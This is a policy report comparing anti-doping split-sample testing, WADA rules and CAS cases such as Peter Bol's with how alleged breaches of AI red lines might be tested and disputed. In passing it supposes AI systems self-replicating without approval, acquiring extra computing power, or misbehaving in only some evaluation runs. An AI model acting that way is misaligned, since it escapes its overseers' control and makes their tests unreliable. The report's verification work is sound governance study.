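# Split-Sample Testing and the Rights of the Accused in Anti-Doping, as a Model for Evidence of AI Breaches

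## What anti-doping tests and AI red lines are

Anti-doping is the system of rules and tests meant to keep banned drugs out of sport. Officials divide an athlete's urine or blood between two sealed bottles, the A sample and the B sample. A laboratory tests A first, and if the result is positive, the athlete may have B tested too and may be in the room when the staff open it. AI has no established equivalent for cases where someone says that a system crossed a red line, a limit it is forbidden to cross, and its developer denies it. Copying the anti-doping procedure is also hard because an AI model can behave differently from one day to the next even if no one has changed it.

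### Who does what in a doping case

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), based in Montreal, writes the anti-doping rules. Its main text, the World Anti-Doping Code (the Code), first took effect in 2004. Equally binding International Standards supply the technical detail, and one of them governs laboratories. *Global Hybrid Public-Private Bodies* (Casini, 2009) describes WADA as an equal public-private partnership, which is unusual for a body with this much power over individuals. WADA lists compliance monitoring, investigations and legal appeals among its activities, so it also oversees the organisations that test athletes.

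Those organisations collect the samples and make the accusations. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* calls them anti-doping organisations. They are the international federation for each sport, the national anti-doping agencies, and the organisers of major events, such as the International Olympic Committee (IOC). An anti-doping organisation can hire a contractor for any part of the job but stays responsible for how the contractor does it.

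The laboratory, usually one that WADA has accredited, analyses the sample and reports any prohibited substance as an adverse analytical finding to the anti-doping organisation, which handles the case and brings any charges. The organisation then has 21 days to tell the athlete, according to *The 2027 Code Companion for Athletes* (2026), a plain-language guide to the new rules. For substances such as testosterone or the blood-booster EPO, it also suspends the athlete while the case is pending. Athletes are under some pressure to settle, because one who admits the violation within 20 days of the charge, gives an explanation and accepts all the consequences can get a quarter off the ban.

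An athlete who fights the charge goes before a hearing panel. From 2027, the panel may not include anyone from the national body for the athlete's sport in the athlete's country, and it should decide within two months of the hearing. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a tribunal in Lausanne, hears final appeals in most international doping cases.

Anti-doping testing rests on the consent of athletes, who accept its rules as a condition of taking part, just as they accept the offside rule. Its proceedings are separate from criminal and civil law. The separation of roles failed when Russia ran a state-sponsored scheme that let its athletes take banned substances while preparing for and competing in international tournaments. According to *The accountability response of the global anti-doping regime*, the scandal raised questions about athletes, local agencies and testing laboratories,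 and about the IOC and WADA above them. In an AI dispute, the accused may well be a state, and a state can pressure a laboratory inside its borders.

### Strict liability

Article 2.1.1 of the Code makes athletes responsible for any prohibited substance found in their samples. The organisation bringing the case does not have to show that the athlete meant to take it, knew about it or was careless. CAS decisions call this strict liability. A runner whose vitamin tablets picked up traces of a steroid at the factory has broken the rule once tests establish that the steroid is in the sample. Being blameless can shorten or remove the ban, but the violation stands. For most substances, any reported quantity is enough for a violation. For some, WADA sets a decision limit that the measured value must exceed.

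This is why these cases depend so heavily on the laboratory. Someone accused of ordinary misconduct can dispute motive or knowledge, but an athlete accused over the presence of a substance can dispute little except the measurement. The right to have it repeated is therefore a large part of the defence. Under the Code, a positive A sample is sufficient proof if the athlete waives the B analysis and nobody performs it. If a laboratory does analyse the B sample, the result must confirm the A finding.

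The Code also has a separate offence of using a prohibited substance, for which athletes have less protection. An anti-doping organisation can prove use by any reliable means, including admissions, witness statements, documents and long-term profiles of an athlete's biological data. It can also rely on an A sample that no B sample confirmed, provided it gives a satisfactory explanation for the missing confirmation, as WADA requires. The B sample is therefore not a defence against every kind of doping charge, and there is no reason to expect its AI counterpart to protect against every kind of charge either.

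The 2027 Code and revised International Standards take effect on 1 January 2027. CAS decisions so far have applied earlier editions of the Code.

### What an AI red line is

An AI red line is a behaviour or use of AI that an agreement or law forbids outright. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* did much to popularise the term. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the appeal, which lists many possible red lines without endorsing any particular one. These candidates differ in what they forbid.

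Some red lines concern what an AI system is able to do. Under OpenAI's safety framework, if a model passes a critical level of hacking capability, the company is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Other red lines concern what a system does, whatever its users ask for. The usual example is self-replication, in which a system copies itself without human approval. A third kind concerns what people do with a system, such as social scoring, in which an authority uses AI to rate people by their conduct. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, and a UNESCO recommendation that all 193 member states adopted calls for its prohibition.

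The difference affects how much a second test can prove. A capability is the closest equivalent to a drug in a sample bottle, because a tester can give the model the same task again and see whether it succeeds. A behaviour may or may not recur. For a forbidden use, running the model again would prove almost nothing. It would show that the model can score citizens, which nobody disputes, but not whether a ministry had used it to do so. Investigators would need records and witnesses to establish that, much as an anti-doping organisation does when it charges an athlete with use.

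Drafters do not always distinguish behaviours from capabilities. The Global Call lists self-replication as a behaviour, but its wording would prohibit systems "capable of" replicating without authorisation. A developer could breach it with a model that had never copied itself.

WADA can publish a list of molecules, and chemists in Cologne and Tokyo will agree on what each one is. AI red lines are seldom defined so precisely. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes setting two boundaries for each line, one for conduct that is definitely acceptable and one for conduct that definitely isn't, and then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. This works well for self-replication because it consists of identifiable actions, but much less well for "power-seeking". A model that acquires extra computing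 power to finish a job its user gave it may be crossing the line or may be doing the job well. Unless the parties settle beforehand which it is, they will still disagree about whether it was a breach, even if a retest reproduces the event perfectly.

The same essay proposes that developers prove before release that their systems will not cross a line, but concedes that they probably cannot do this for systems built on today's language models. In sport, the accusing organisation has to prove its case after an alleged violation. A right to a second test fits more naturally with this arrangement because the athlete has an accusation to answer.

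### How far governments have got

As of early December 2026, no worldwide agreement both sets AI red lines and provides a way to enforce them, and no international tribunal rules on alleged breaches. Some jurisdictions have binding law, notably the EU, where regulators can enforce its bans. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI opened for signature in 2024. Most other measures are voluntary.

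The Global Call, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed it. With less than a month left, governments are far from agreeing. In February 2026, 91 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration at a summit in New Delhi, but CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes it as voluntary and non-binding. A red line on autonomous weapons has perhaps the longest history of support, but talks on them in Geneva ended on 21 November with a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

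Two days later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Accounts differ on how firm his request was. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop the framework within a year and to put independent oversight in place. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's own news text, quotes a call to "begin discussions" on one. The framework would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A rule about second tests would belong in this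 part of the proposal. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to complete the work.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but that neither side has explained how this would work. Their governments had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. Without a mechanism, there would be no established way to handle an accusation that one side had broken such a promise. Inside the United States, an agreement that technology executives signed with President Trump in September relies mainly on self-regulation, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

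Consent is the obvious gap in the analogy. Athletes must accept the Code to compete, and AI has no equivalent rule. The closest proposal also came up in Barbados, where the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued by video that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security backed by 18 heads of state and government. If governments adopted that condition, they could also make market access depend on accepting a testing procedure.

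### Models, prompts and evaluation runs

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. Copying the weights copies the model, but not everything that determines how it acts.

A prompt is the text that goes into the model. It includes the user's request and usually a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a company writes and the user may never see. A computer uses the prompt and the model's weights to calculate a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This picking is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often it selects less likely words. At temperature T, the software draws each word in proportion to its original probability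 raised to the power 1/T. If one word has an 80% chance and the only alternative has 20%, the likelier word's chance rises to about 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 67% at a temperature of 2.

Many systems also have tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, and filters that block some requests or answers. The weights, system prompt, tools, filters, sampling settings and the software that serves the model make up its configuration. Changing any one of these may change how the model acts.

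An evaluation is a test of a model. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that measure capability, and red teams are people whose job is to provoke failures. In an evaluation run, the tester fixes a configuration, gives the model a task, records what it writes and does, and has a person or a program score the record. When the model works through a long task with tools, one different word early on can change the rest of the run.

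A clean second evaluation run does far less to clear a developer than a clean B sample does to clear an athlete. The B bottle holds part of the same urine as the A bottle, but a second run is a new event. If a model misbehaves in one run out of ten, a single retest will miss the behaviour nine times out of ten, even though the original report was accurate.

Gasser (2026) argued in *AI's Measurement Trap* that the tests used to verify AI models come from the same competitive pressures and institutional incentives as the models. If so, a second test by the same people, or by others with the same incentives, might repeat the first one's mistakes.

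### Has anyone proposed this before?

People who write about checking compliance with AI agreements tend to borrow from nuclear arms control. The title of *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names two of the models, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Global Call also suggests a verification body like the IAEA. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) started from an IAEA framework and mentions a practice fairly close to a second test. When some kinds of finding are ambiguous, the agency commonly re-establishes a nuclear facility's inventory, which is slow and expensive. Unlike the B sample, which is a right of the accused athlete, this repeat serves the inspectors.

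Other work approaches the problem by looking at the tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has a section on verifying that model evaluations are conducted properly, partly so that rival countries could trust evaluations of each other's systems. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left to future research how a verification agency would handle disputes over non-compliance, which is when an accused party would ask for a retest. In 2009, well before AI red lines were a topic, Casini asked whether WADA could be a model for global governance in general.

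Searches of the web and research preprints found no published proposal to apply the A and B sample procedure to AI, though the searches were not exhaustive and one may exist. This report therefore adapts the procedure to AI by drawing on how laboratories and tribunals handle disputed doping samples and how developers and government institutes test AI models today.

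## The A sample and the B sample

### From the athlete to the laboratory

Suppose a doping control officer visits a cyclist at home in February 2027, a month after the new rules take effect. The cyclist has to provide at least 90 millilitres of urine, then divides it between two bottles and seals them in front of the officer. Both bottles carry the same code number, which also goes on a form, but the laboratory's copy of the form omits the cyclist's name. A courier takes the bottles away. WADA's *International Standard for Testing* sets the rules for this stage, which are meant to keep samples intact, identifiable and secure until they reach the laboratory.

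An earlier draft of WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (ISL) sets out what staff do when a sample reaches the laboratory. They record the date, time and recipient, then inspect both bottles for leaks, faulty seals and mismatched codes. They also note whether the urine in the two bottles looks different. If something is wrong, they ask the anti-doping organisation whether to go ahead. From then on they keep a chain of custody, a log of everyone who handles the sample and what they do with it. They freeze the B bottle unopened.

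If one bottle arrives broken or empty, the laboratory may split the contents of the other, with the organisation's permission. It opens the bottle in front of the athlete or an independent witness, treats one part as the A sample and reseals the rest as B. It can do much the same when it retests a stored sample with a newer method. The athlete still gets a second test, but it is a weaker safeguard because anything that got into the bottle before the split is in both parts.

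### Screening and confirmation

The first analysis is a screening test, which picks out samples that may contain a prohibited substance. A technician takes a small portion from the A bottle and runs it alongside control samples, some with the substance and some without. The usual technique is chromatography followed by mass spectrometry. Chromatography separates the chemicals in the urine by how fast they travel through a column, and mass spectrometry identifies them by the masses of their fragments.

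The laboratory must confirm a suspicious screening result before reporting an adverse analytical finding. It takes a fresh portion from the A bottle, checks that its internal code still matches the code on the bottle, and carries out the confirmation procedure. This second analysis must be at least as good as the first at distinguishing similar substances, and where possible it should prepare or analyse the urine differently. Two qualified scientists independently review the result before the laboratory reports it. Under WADA's draft, a screening mistake does not invalidate a properly confirmed finding.

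By the time the cyclist hears about the suspicious result, the laboratory has tested the A sample twice. If a dirty test tube caused the screening result, the second test, on a fresh portion of the sample, should have revealed it. The B test adds urine from a different bottle, which nobody has opened since the cyclist sealed it.

### Decision limits

Threshold substances are those with a decision limit. Some are medicines that athletes may take in limited amounts, such as the asthma drug salbutamol, and others are hormones that everyone's body makes, such as growth hormone. The laboratory has to show how much of the substance is present, so it measures three portions of the A sample, if there is enough, and takes the mean.

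Under the final text of WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), a mean above the limit establishes with at least 95% confidence that the true level is above the permitted threshold. The limit for a medicine therefore has to be higher than the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 units and the laboratory's results follow a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of 10. Five per cent of results will be more than 1.645 standard deviations too high, so the limit should be 100 + 1.645 × 10, or about 116. An athlete whose true level is exactly 100 would exceed that limit by chance one time in 20, and an athlete whose true level is 90 would exceed it roughly once in 250 tests.

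Hormones need a different approach because there is no permitted dose on which to base a limit. WADA instead sets limits from the levels found in reference populations. These limits already include a margin for measurement error, so laboratories do not add another. Some athletes have disputed such limits at CAS.

Changes to a limit favour the athlete. If WADA lowers a limit, laboratories may not apply the new one to samples collected before it takes effect, but if WADA raises a limit, they must apply the new one as soon as WADA publishes it. For certain threshold medicines, any amount counts, even one below the limit, if the urine also contains a diuretic or another masking agent, unless the athlete has the necessary medical exemptions.

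### Asking for the B test, or not

The anti-doping organisation checks for an innocent explanation before it writes to the cyclist. The cyclist may have a medical exemption or may have taken the drug in a permitted way, or a departure from the testing rules may have caused the result. If none of these applies, WADA's *International Standard for Results Management* requires the organisation to send the athlete a notice explaining the right to have the B sample analysed, the deadline for requesting the analysis and the chance to attend it. The athlete can also request the documentation package, which contains the laboratory's records of its work on the A sample.

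The cyclist may have only nine days to decide whether to request the B test. The organisation can take up to 21 days to send the notice, and it should tell the laboratory whether to test B within 30 days of the A report. WADA also says that athletes cannot delay the request on the grounds that the documentation package has not arrived, so the cyclist may have to choose before seeing any of the laboratory's data. The organisation may charge for both the package and the B test. If the organisation misses the 21-day deadline, the finding still stands, and WADA deals with the delay separately as a compliance problem.

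An athlete who lets the deadline pass may lose the right to a B test for good and face the charge on the A result alone. WADA still lets the organisation order the test at its discretion, and a cautious organisation might do so to prevent a later argument about whether the athlete had understood the waiver. If the laboratory hears nothing before the normal storage period ends, it moves both bottles to long-term storage, where an untested B sample may remain for years.

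Athletes cannot take the leftover urine to a laboratory of their choice instead of relying on the B test, as The Conversation's *What went wrong in Peter Bol's doping case* explains. They can have hair, nails or saliva tested, but a clean result does not count against a positive urine or blood sample. Their other option is to obtain the laboratory's records and find an expert to interpret them.

### Opening the B bottle and confirming the result

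The B analysis normally takes place in the same laboratory as the A analysis, ideally within 30 days of the A report. If the cyclist cannot make the scheduled date, the organisation proposes at least two others. If they do not agree on a date within 20 days of the request, the test goes ahead in front of an independent witness. The organisation can insist on an early date if the sample might degrade or a major event is close.

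The athlete or the witness first checks that the seal is intact and the code matches the collection form. If either refuses to sign because of a problem with the seal or the code, the laboratory stops and asks the organisation what to do. Otherwise, staff open the bottle, take what they need and reseal it. If the A sample contained several prohibited substances and the B sample has too little urine to confirm them all, staff start with the one that could bring the longest ban.

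Article 5.3.4.1.4 of the ISL defines what counts as confirmation, and the test is often less demanding than it was for A.

| Substance | What A must show | What B must show |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold (most substances) | The substance is present and, for some, the estimated amount is above a minimum reporting level | The substance is present |
| Threshold medicine, such as salbutamol | The substance is present and the amount exceeds the decision limit | The substance is present |
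| Threshold hormone made by the body, such as growth hormone | The amount exceeds the decision limit, or the hormone came from outside the body | The same as for A |

The A and B analyses do not have to detect the same molecule. One may detect the drug and the other a metabolite, a chemical that the body turns the drug into, provided that each identifies the drug conclusively.

The rule for medicines such as salbutamol is hard on athletes near the limit. Athletes may inhale the drug, so nobody disputes its presence and the case depends on the amount. But the laboratory does not have to measure the amount in the B sample. An athlete whose A sample measured 120 against a limit of 116 gets no chance to show that B would have measured 110. In WADA's favour, the decision limit already allows for uncertainty, and the A result is a mean of three measurements. However, a calibration error that day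 could make all three too high, and a second measurement on another day might reveal it.

For hormones, the laboratory also measures the B sample, and the result must again exceed the limit, but it does not have to be close to the A result. With a limit of 116, readings of 150 for A and 117 for B count as a confirmed finding, although a gap that large might make an expert suspect a problem with one of the bottles.

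### Repeats and negative results

A laboratory may repeat the B analysis for reasons such as a failed control sample, another chemical obscuring the signal, or an inconclusive result. The repeat nullifies the earlier result, and the laboratory must record its reason for repeating the analysis in the documentation package. If too little remains of the portion it took the first time, the laboratory must reopen the bottle under the same conditions as before.

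Requiring a reason matters because the laboratory could otherwise repeat the test until it got the result it expected. If a test gives a false positive one time in 20, testing a clean sample ten times would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. The laboratory still has some discretion in deciding what counts as "inconclusive", but the athlete's expert can check the record.

If the final B result is negative, the laboratory must report the whole test as negative, even though the A result was positive. It tells the organisation and WADA immediately, investigates the discrepancy and should report the cause within seven days. The organisation then drops the matter unless it charges the athlete with use instead of presence, in which case the suspension may continue.

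The rules contain nothing on how often B fails to confirm A. WADA warns that A may still have been right when this happens, because the substance may have degraded while B was in storage. For hormones with a threshold, random variation in measurement can also make B fail to confirm A. If the standard deviation is 10 units, an athlete whose true level is 10 units above the limit will test below it about one time in six. The athlete wins on the charge of presence whatever the cause, but a negative B does not establish that the athlete is clean. The American sprinter Marion Jones tested positive for EPO in 2006, but her B sample did not confirm it, and the case ended. The next year she admitted that she had used steroids earlier in her career.

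### Which errors a second bottle catches

How much protection the B sample gives depends on what went wrong with the A sample. Some errors affect only one bottle, such as when a technician mixes up two test tubes or contaminates one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that such errors produce a false positive in one out of 10,000 clean samples, and that errors in the two bottles are independent. The chance that both samples give false positives is then 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million.

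Other errors affect both bottles. The collection vessel may have been dirty before the cyclist divided the urine, or the method may mistake a harmless chemical for a banned one. Suppose such errors occur in one clean sample out of 50,000. They would be a fifth as common as errors in the A bottle alone, but the B test would not detect them.

Out of 100 million clean samples, the A test would wrongly flag about 12,000, of which 10,000 come from errors specific to that bottle and 2,000 from shared causes. The B test would clear all but one of the 10,000 and none of the 2,000. That spares five out of six of the wrongly accused athletes, but 2,001 would still have a confirmed positive, all but one because of a shared cause. Testing a third bottle would, on average, spare only the one athlete whose two bottles had gone wrong separately.

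This is why the error rate of a single test is a poor guide to the reliability of two. An accused athlete needs to know how often the second test is wrong when the first one was. In this example that is 2,001 out of 12,000, or about one in six, even though the laboratory could truthfully say that an error with any one bottle happens only once in 10,000 tests. The same calculation applies to an AI tester whose scoring program mistakes a permitted action for a breach, since a second run would use the same program.

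Hormone limits can produce the same error in both samples even when the laboratory makes no mistakes. If one healthy person in 10,000 naturally has a level above the limit, that person will tend to exceed it in both bottles, and the B sample will confirm an unfair result. A contaminated vitamin tablet does not cause this kind of error, because the drug really was in the athlete's body and both results are correct.

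Many errors fall between the two extremes. The same laboratory usually tests both the A and B samples, so it may use the same instruments and reference materials and interpret the results in the same way. A different technician on a different day will catch some of the resulting mistakes.

The procedure can also correct only false positives. Nobody opens B to check a negative A, so it never catches a doped athlete whom the first test missed. It will even let off a few whom the first test caught. If B failed to confirm 2% of correct findings because the drug had degraded, 20 out of every 1,000 guilty athletes who asked for the test would escape a charge of presence. Anti-doping authorities accept such errors to protect athletes from false accusations. The parties to an AI agreement would have to decide how many to accept, and might reasonably accept fewer where the alleged breach was very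 dangerous.

### The Peter Bol case

The Australian runner Peter Bol came fourth in the 800 metres at the Tokyo Olympics. On 11 October 2022 he gave a urine sample out of competition, and the WADA-accredited laboratory in Australia reported synthetic EPO in the A bottle. EPO is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen. Athletics Australia, the sport's national governing body, suspended him on 10 January 2023, as the Code required. Bol said he was innocent and asked for the B test.

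EPO is harder to judge than most drugs because everyone's body makes it. Laboratories draw the proteins in the urine through a gel, with the athlete's sample in one lane and control samples in others. Natural and synthetic EPO travel slightly different distances, and an expert examines the resulting bands to decide whether any of the EPO is synthetic. Because this takes judgement, the laboratory must get a second opinion from a member of WADA's EPO working group before it reports a positive or doubtful result, according to the *Statement on the Peter Bol matter* from Sport Integrity Australia, which runs the country's anti-doping programme. So a second expert had already reviewed Bol's positive A result before the laboratory reported it.

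On 14 February the agency announced that the B sample had produced an atypical finding, a result that needs further investigation. Since this did not confirm the A sample's result, Bol's suspension ended after five weeks, but the investigation continued. He said on social media that he had been exonerated. Sport Integrity Commission Te Kahu Raunui's *Peter Bol and the case of the atypical test* (2023) points out that the Australian agency had been clear that an atypical finding was not a negative test.

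Bol's side obtained the laboratory's records and gave them to five outside scientists. His lawyers, Global Sports Advocates (2023), wrote to the agency on 20 March that none of the five had found evidence of synthetic EPO in either bottle. According to the lawyers, one of them, the chemistry professor David Chen, did not know who Bol was when he did the analysis. The other four, Nissen-Meyer, Skotland and colleagues, worked without pay. They objected that in every test the athlete's lane contained far more natural EPO than the lanes with the negative controls. A heavily loaded lane tends to produce a wider band, so a lightly loaded control is a poor guide to how far natural EPO alone would have spread. The defence had retained these scientists, which is a reason for some caution. If they were right, though, the A and B tests shared the same flaw, and a B test done in the same way could not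 be relied on to expose it.

Sport Integrity Australia then sent the samples to a different accredited laboratory and brought in a different EPO expert recognised by WADA. It could do this partly because it had not charged Bol. Once an athlete faces a charge for the presence of a banned substance, WADA's rules allow further analysis of the sample only if the athlete consents or a hearing panel approves.

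Sport Integrity Australia announced on 1 August that the new analysis had produced "varying expert opinions" and that the A sample was now reported as negative. The agency dropped the case, almost ten months after Bol had given the sample. ESPN reported that the agency had found the original positive to be wrong, but the agency's own statement mentions only the disagreement among experts and the revised result.

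The B test ended Bol's suspension, but ending the case took another laboratory and another expert. Testing a second bottle is a good way to find out whether something happened to the first. When the dispute is over how to read a faint band on a gel, it helps more to have someone else read it.

Another possibility is that the first reading was right. WADA lists EPO-type drugs among the substances that may degrade in storage, and the sample was four months old when the B result came out. Degradation could explain the doubtful B result, and perhaps the negative result when the second laboratory re-examined the A sample. Neither of the agency's statements settles the question. According to The Express Tribune's *EPO testing process questioned* (2023), Athletics Australia's officials questioned the testing process when the case closed, and WADA agreed to review how laboratories analyse EPO.

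## The athlete's right to be present

CAS has thrown out positive results because the athlete never had the chance to be present in the laboratory. In one of those cases, the athlete did not even dispute that the drug was in the sample. Being present would not have settled Peter Bol's case, though, because it depended on how experts read a faint band on a gel.

### What the athlete may watch

If the cyclist asks for the B test, WADA's ISL for 2027 gives the cyclist and up to two representatives the right to be present while staff open the B bottle, take out portions for testing and reseal it. They have no equivalent right to watch the analysis, which decides the case. The cyclist has to ask, and the laboratory's director or a designee has to agree. The cyclist and one representative then get a "reasonable opportunity" to observe, provided they follow instructions and keep to the laboratory's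 working hours and safety rules.

In an earlier draft, WADA did not require the director's approval and asked only that visitors not disrupt the laboratory's work. The final text doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusing, so an athlete who is refused has little basis for a challenge. The extent of the right came up at CAS in the case of Yuliya Chepalova, a Russian cross-country skier accused of using EPO. CAS described the issue as the right to attend the B sample's "opening and analysis", which could easily mean staying until the analysis ends, whereas WADA's 2027 wording is clearer and gives the athlete a narrower right.

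The cyclist could bring a chemist as a representative, but the chemist would have to watch mostly in silence. Visitors may ask only the director or the director's designate about the analysis, and only the laboratory may interpret the data. Any argument about what the data mean has to wait for the documentation package. Bol's outside experts worked from records, and attending the analysis would probably have added little to their work.

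A translator and someone from the anti-doping organisation may also attend. The director can limit the number of people in restricted areas for safety or security.

### Signatures, witnesses and empty chairs

Before staff open the bottle, the cyclist or a representative signs the laboratory's paperwork to confirm that the seal is sound, that the bottle shows no sign of tampering and that its code matches the collection form. The same person signs again afterwards to confirm that they saw staff open the bottle and take the portions, and that staff resealed it properly. If staff have several identical new seals, they should let the signatory choose one, presumably so that nobody can prepare a particular seal in advance.

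If the cyclist refuses to sign before the bottle is opened, the test stops only if the complaint is about the seal, the code or signs of tampering. If the cyclist has another reason, such as an objection to the method, the laboratory tells the organisation, records the reason and goes ahead. It also carries on if the cyclist refuses to sign afterwards, whatever the reason, and the cyclist then has only a written objection on the test report. This is a little odd when the complaint is that staff resealed the bottle badly, because they may need that bottle again if the B test has to be repeated.

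Staff can remove anyone who disobeys instructions or disturbs the work, and they must report the removal to the organisation. Interference may also amount to tampering, a separate doping offence that an athlete can commit even if their sample is clean. WADA does not specify when a protest becomes interference, so an athlete who sees a technician reach for the wrong tube would be wise to tell the director rather than physically intervene.

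If the cyclist declines to come, will not attend on the date set, or remains unavailable after reasonable attempts to find another date, the organisation must tell the laboratory to go ahead in front of an independent witness. The same applies when the cyclist cannot make an urgent date that the organisation has good reason to insist on. A witness may also attend when the cyclist does, which seems sensible because the cyclist and the laboratory may later remember the opening differently.

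The witness only checks that nobody has tampered with the bottle and that the code is right. Nobody expects the witness to know chemistry or to ask the difficult questions that an athlete's own expert might ask. The laboratory chooses the witness in consultation with the organisation, and WADA gives the athlete no say. A developer or state accused of crossing an AI red line would probably object, with some reason, because the people whose work is in dispute would be choosing the person who vouches for it.

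### Openings that athletes missed

In the earliest of the leading cases, CAS identifies the athlete only as "T.", a rhythmic gymnast. Sportcal's *Gymnastics Withdraws Two Medals for Doping* (2002) names her as Irina Tchachina of Russia. She gave a sample at the Goodwill Games in Brisbane in August 2001, and the laboratory found furosemide, a banned diuretic. She asked for the B test on 8 November. The laboratory carried it out six days later and confirmed the result. Under its own rules, the International Gymnastics Federation had to tell her national federation when the test would be, but it told neither the national federation nor Tchachina. The international federation suspended her for a year, with a further year on probation.

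At CAS the gymnastics federation admitted the mistake but called it minor. The argument was reasonable, because CAS normally overlooks procedural errors unless they cast doubt on the result. It did so in this case when Tchachina complained that someone else had signed the B report on the analyst's behalf. She did not deny that her urine contained furosemide, but CAS (2003) ruled that the failure to notify her invalidated the entire urine test, including the A result. The panel accepted that an error could be this serious even if it was unlikely to affect the outcome.

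Part of the panel's reason was that a gymnast had essentially only two direct rights in the testing process, to request the B test and to request that another laboratory do it. Athletes can no longer have another laboratory do the B test unless WADA approves an exception in writing, which arguably makes it more important that they can at least watch.

Tchachina had admitted taking a supplement called Hyper, and her trainer had bought some unusually cheap bottles of it online just before the Games. A Moscow laboratory tested these pills and found about 19 milligrams of furosemide in each. The CAS panel considered the proof overwhelming and found that she had committed a doping offence, even though the gymnastics federation could not rely on its test.

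The Finnish biathlete Kaisa Varis tested positive for EPO in 2008. She had already served a doping ban as a cross-country skier, and the International Biathlon Union banned her for life. Varis had asked for her representative to attend the opening and analysis of the B sample, and the union did not make reasonable efforts to arrange it. In 2009 CAS disregarded the B result and annulled the ban. Its panel wrote that an athlete's chance to observe the opening and testing is important enough to enforce even when all the other evidence points to guilt. A later panel relied on this reasoning in the case of the Chinese judoka Wen Tong.

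Wen won Olympic gold in 2008 and the world title in Rotterdam in August 2009. Her A sample from Rotterdam contained clenbuterol, a banned drug that sometimes turns up in meat. The International Judo Federation notified the Chinese Judo Association, not Wen, and she learned of the result 40 days after the laboratory found it. By her account, Chinese officials told her that asking for the B test would only antagonise the international federation. She asked anyway, and they then guided her in writing a letter that accepted responsibility and blamed pork from a barbecue. They later dictated a statement withdrawing her request. The Chinese association had withdrawn it the day before without telling her.

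The international federation had the B sample tested anyway on 25 November, without telling Wen, and the result was positive. She says she discovered her two-year ban on the internet the following May.

CAS (2011) annulled the ban. The judo rules, like the Code, let the federation rely on the A sample alone only if nobody tested the B sample. The federation had no proof left because it had tested B, which ruled out relying on A alone, and had not invited Wen, which made the B result unusable.

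The federation argued that she had given up her right to attend by withdrawing her request for the B test. The panel replied that the right applies no matter who asks for the test. The federation also argued that she could not accept the A result in her letter and then object to the B test. But she did not learn of the B test until after the federation had decided to suspend her, and the federation had plainly not relied on her admission, since it went on to test the B sample. If her withdrawal was valid, which the panel did not decide, the federation would have done better to leave the B sample in the freezer, and it never explained why it had not done so.

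During the appeal, the federation offered to test the B sample again and asked the panel to hold any refusal against Wen. She refused, but the panel did not hold it against her because someone had broken the seal long before in her absence. Wen kept her world title. The panel added that its decision did not exonerate her and that it was not ruling on whether she had taken clenbuterol.

Wen's case also shows the risk of sending notice through an intermediary. Her national association had its own interests, and some of its officials appear to have decided what she should know and want. A notice sent to a government ministry might reach an accused AI developer just as late, or with similar advice.

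The Russian high jumper Anna Chicherova won bronze at the 2008 Beijing Olympics. As CAS recounts, the first analysis of her sample found nothing. The IOC stores Olympic samples for retesting, and a new analysis in 2016 found a steroid in hers. She was not there when the laboratory opened and split the B sample. CAS dismissed her appeal, ruling that if she had a right to attend, she had exercised it by sending someone, whether or not she had officially named that person as her representative.

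WADA's 2027 rules are more explicit about cases like hers. If a laboratory splits a stored B sample for a retest, it must invite the athlete to watch the splitting. The athlete is not allowed to watch the analysis of the half that replaces the A sample. If the laboratory later tests the other half, the athlete's ordinary rights apply.

### Why throw out a result that is probably right?

The position in Varis makes more sense as the conclusion of a longer argument than on its own, where it looks extreme. CAS panels supplied some of the steps below, and the fourth and fifth are a reconstruction of what seems to connect them.

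1. Athletes are strictly liable, so the laboratory's result is close to being the whole case against them.
2. The organisation and its laboratory control the bottle, the method and the timetable, and the athlete has few rights with which to check on them.
3. Staff can break the original seal only once. If a federation refuses to hear an athlete's arguments, CAS can hear them on appeal, but it cannot put the athlete in the room after the event.
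4. An absent athlete cannot show what went wrong at the opening, because the evidence is exactly what the athlete missed.
5. If athletes had to show that their absence made a difference, organisations could ignore the right at almost no cost.
6. A tribunal should therefore disregard the B result, however strong the rest of the evidence is.

The claims about strict liability and control are hard to dispute. The point about the seal is also correct for urine, but it depends on the fact that a laboratory cannot make a perfect copy of an unopened B sample. If it could, it could correct its mistake by inviting the athlete and starting again. Computer files are easy to copy, so a tribunal for AI disputes might have less reason to discard a finding permanently, as long as someone had kept an untouched copy of everything that mattered.

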